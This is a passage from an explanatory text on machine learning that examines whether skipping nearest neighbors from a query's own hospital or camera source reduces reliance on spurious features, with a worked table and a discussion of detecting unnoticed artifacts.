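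There seem to be no published tests of how this rule affects a classifier's votes. The closest evidence is the paired-camera experiment by Ramos and colleagues, where encoders did worse when the pictures of other scenes came from the query's own type of camera. Skipping that type would have removed those distractors without removing the right answer, which always came from the other type. In a classifier's memory, however, many of the right answers come from the query's own source, so the rule would remove them too.

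The earlier illustration of additive similarity, where 95% of the 1,000 examples per class follow the pattern, gives an idea of the drawback. Suppose the spurious feature is the hospital, and the search skips every example from the query's own hospital. The table shows the share of the roughly 47 nearest neighbors that have the right label.

| Search | Typical query | Counterexample query |
|---|---|---|
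| All stored examples | Over 99% | 55% |
| Other hospital only | 54% | Over 99% |

The rule improves the results for the counterexample query but worsens them just as much for the typical one, which now has only 50 stored examples of its own class to match. Since 95% of queries are typical, most results get worse. Using fewer neighbors helps, since about 90% of the typical query's nearest six would still have the right label. The rule would do no harm if both hospitals had supplied equal numbers of each class, but then it would hardly be needed.

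The rule makes the most sense when the query's own source has no examples of some class. In the invented table of tissue patches, Hospital C supplied 600 normal patches and no tumors. Skipping Hospital C's patches when the query also comes from Hospital C would remove those 600 misleading candidates and leave plenty of both classes from Hospitals A and B. But for a query from Hospital A, the only tumors left would come from two patients at Hospital B.

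Skipping neighbors from the query's own source may not remove the artifact, because other sources can share it. Three of Camelyon's five centers use the same scanner model, so a search that skips one of them may find neighbors from the other two. If the query comes from a new hospital, the memory has no images from that hospital to skip, but some may come from the same scanner model.

### Features that nobody has noticed

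Nearly all these repairs require someone to know or suspect which feature is spurious. Kobs and Hotho replaced backgrounds because they suspected backgrounds, and a search can exclude matches from the query's hospital only if someone recorded the hospital. The horse watermark went unnoticed for years, so nobody would have applied a targeted repair to it during that time.

Some methods require less prior knowledge of the spurious features. Kauffmann and colleagues used BiLRP to find the printed text without a record of where the X-rays came from, although someone still had to look at the highlighted regions and recognize the problem. Strong alterations during training can weaken traces that nobody has listed, but only if the alterations disturb them. Whitening doesn't require naming a feature, but the tests described earlier covered only linear classifiers, not neighbor votes.

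A repair that removes one spurious feature can make another feature more important, as the edited sentence pairs did with the word "not". After any repair, a designer should therefore test counterexample queries for other features as well as the targeted one.
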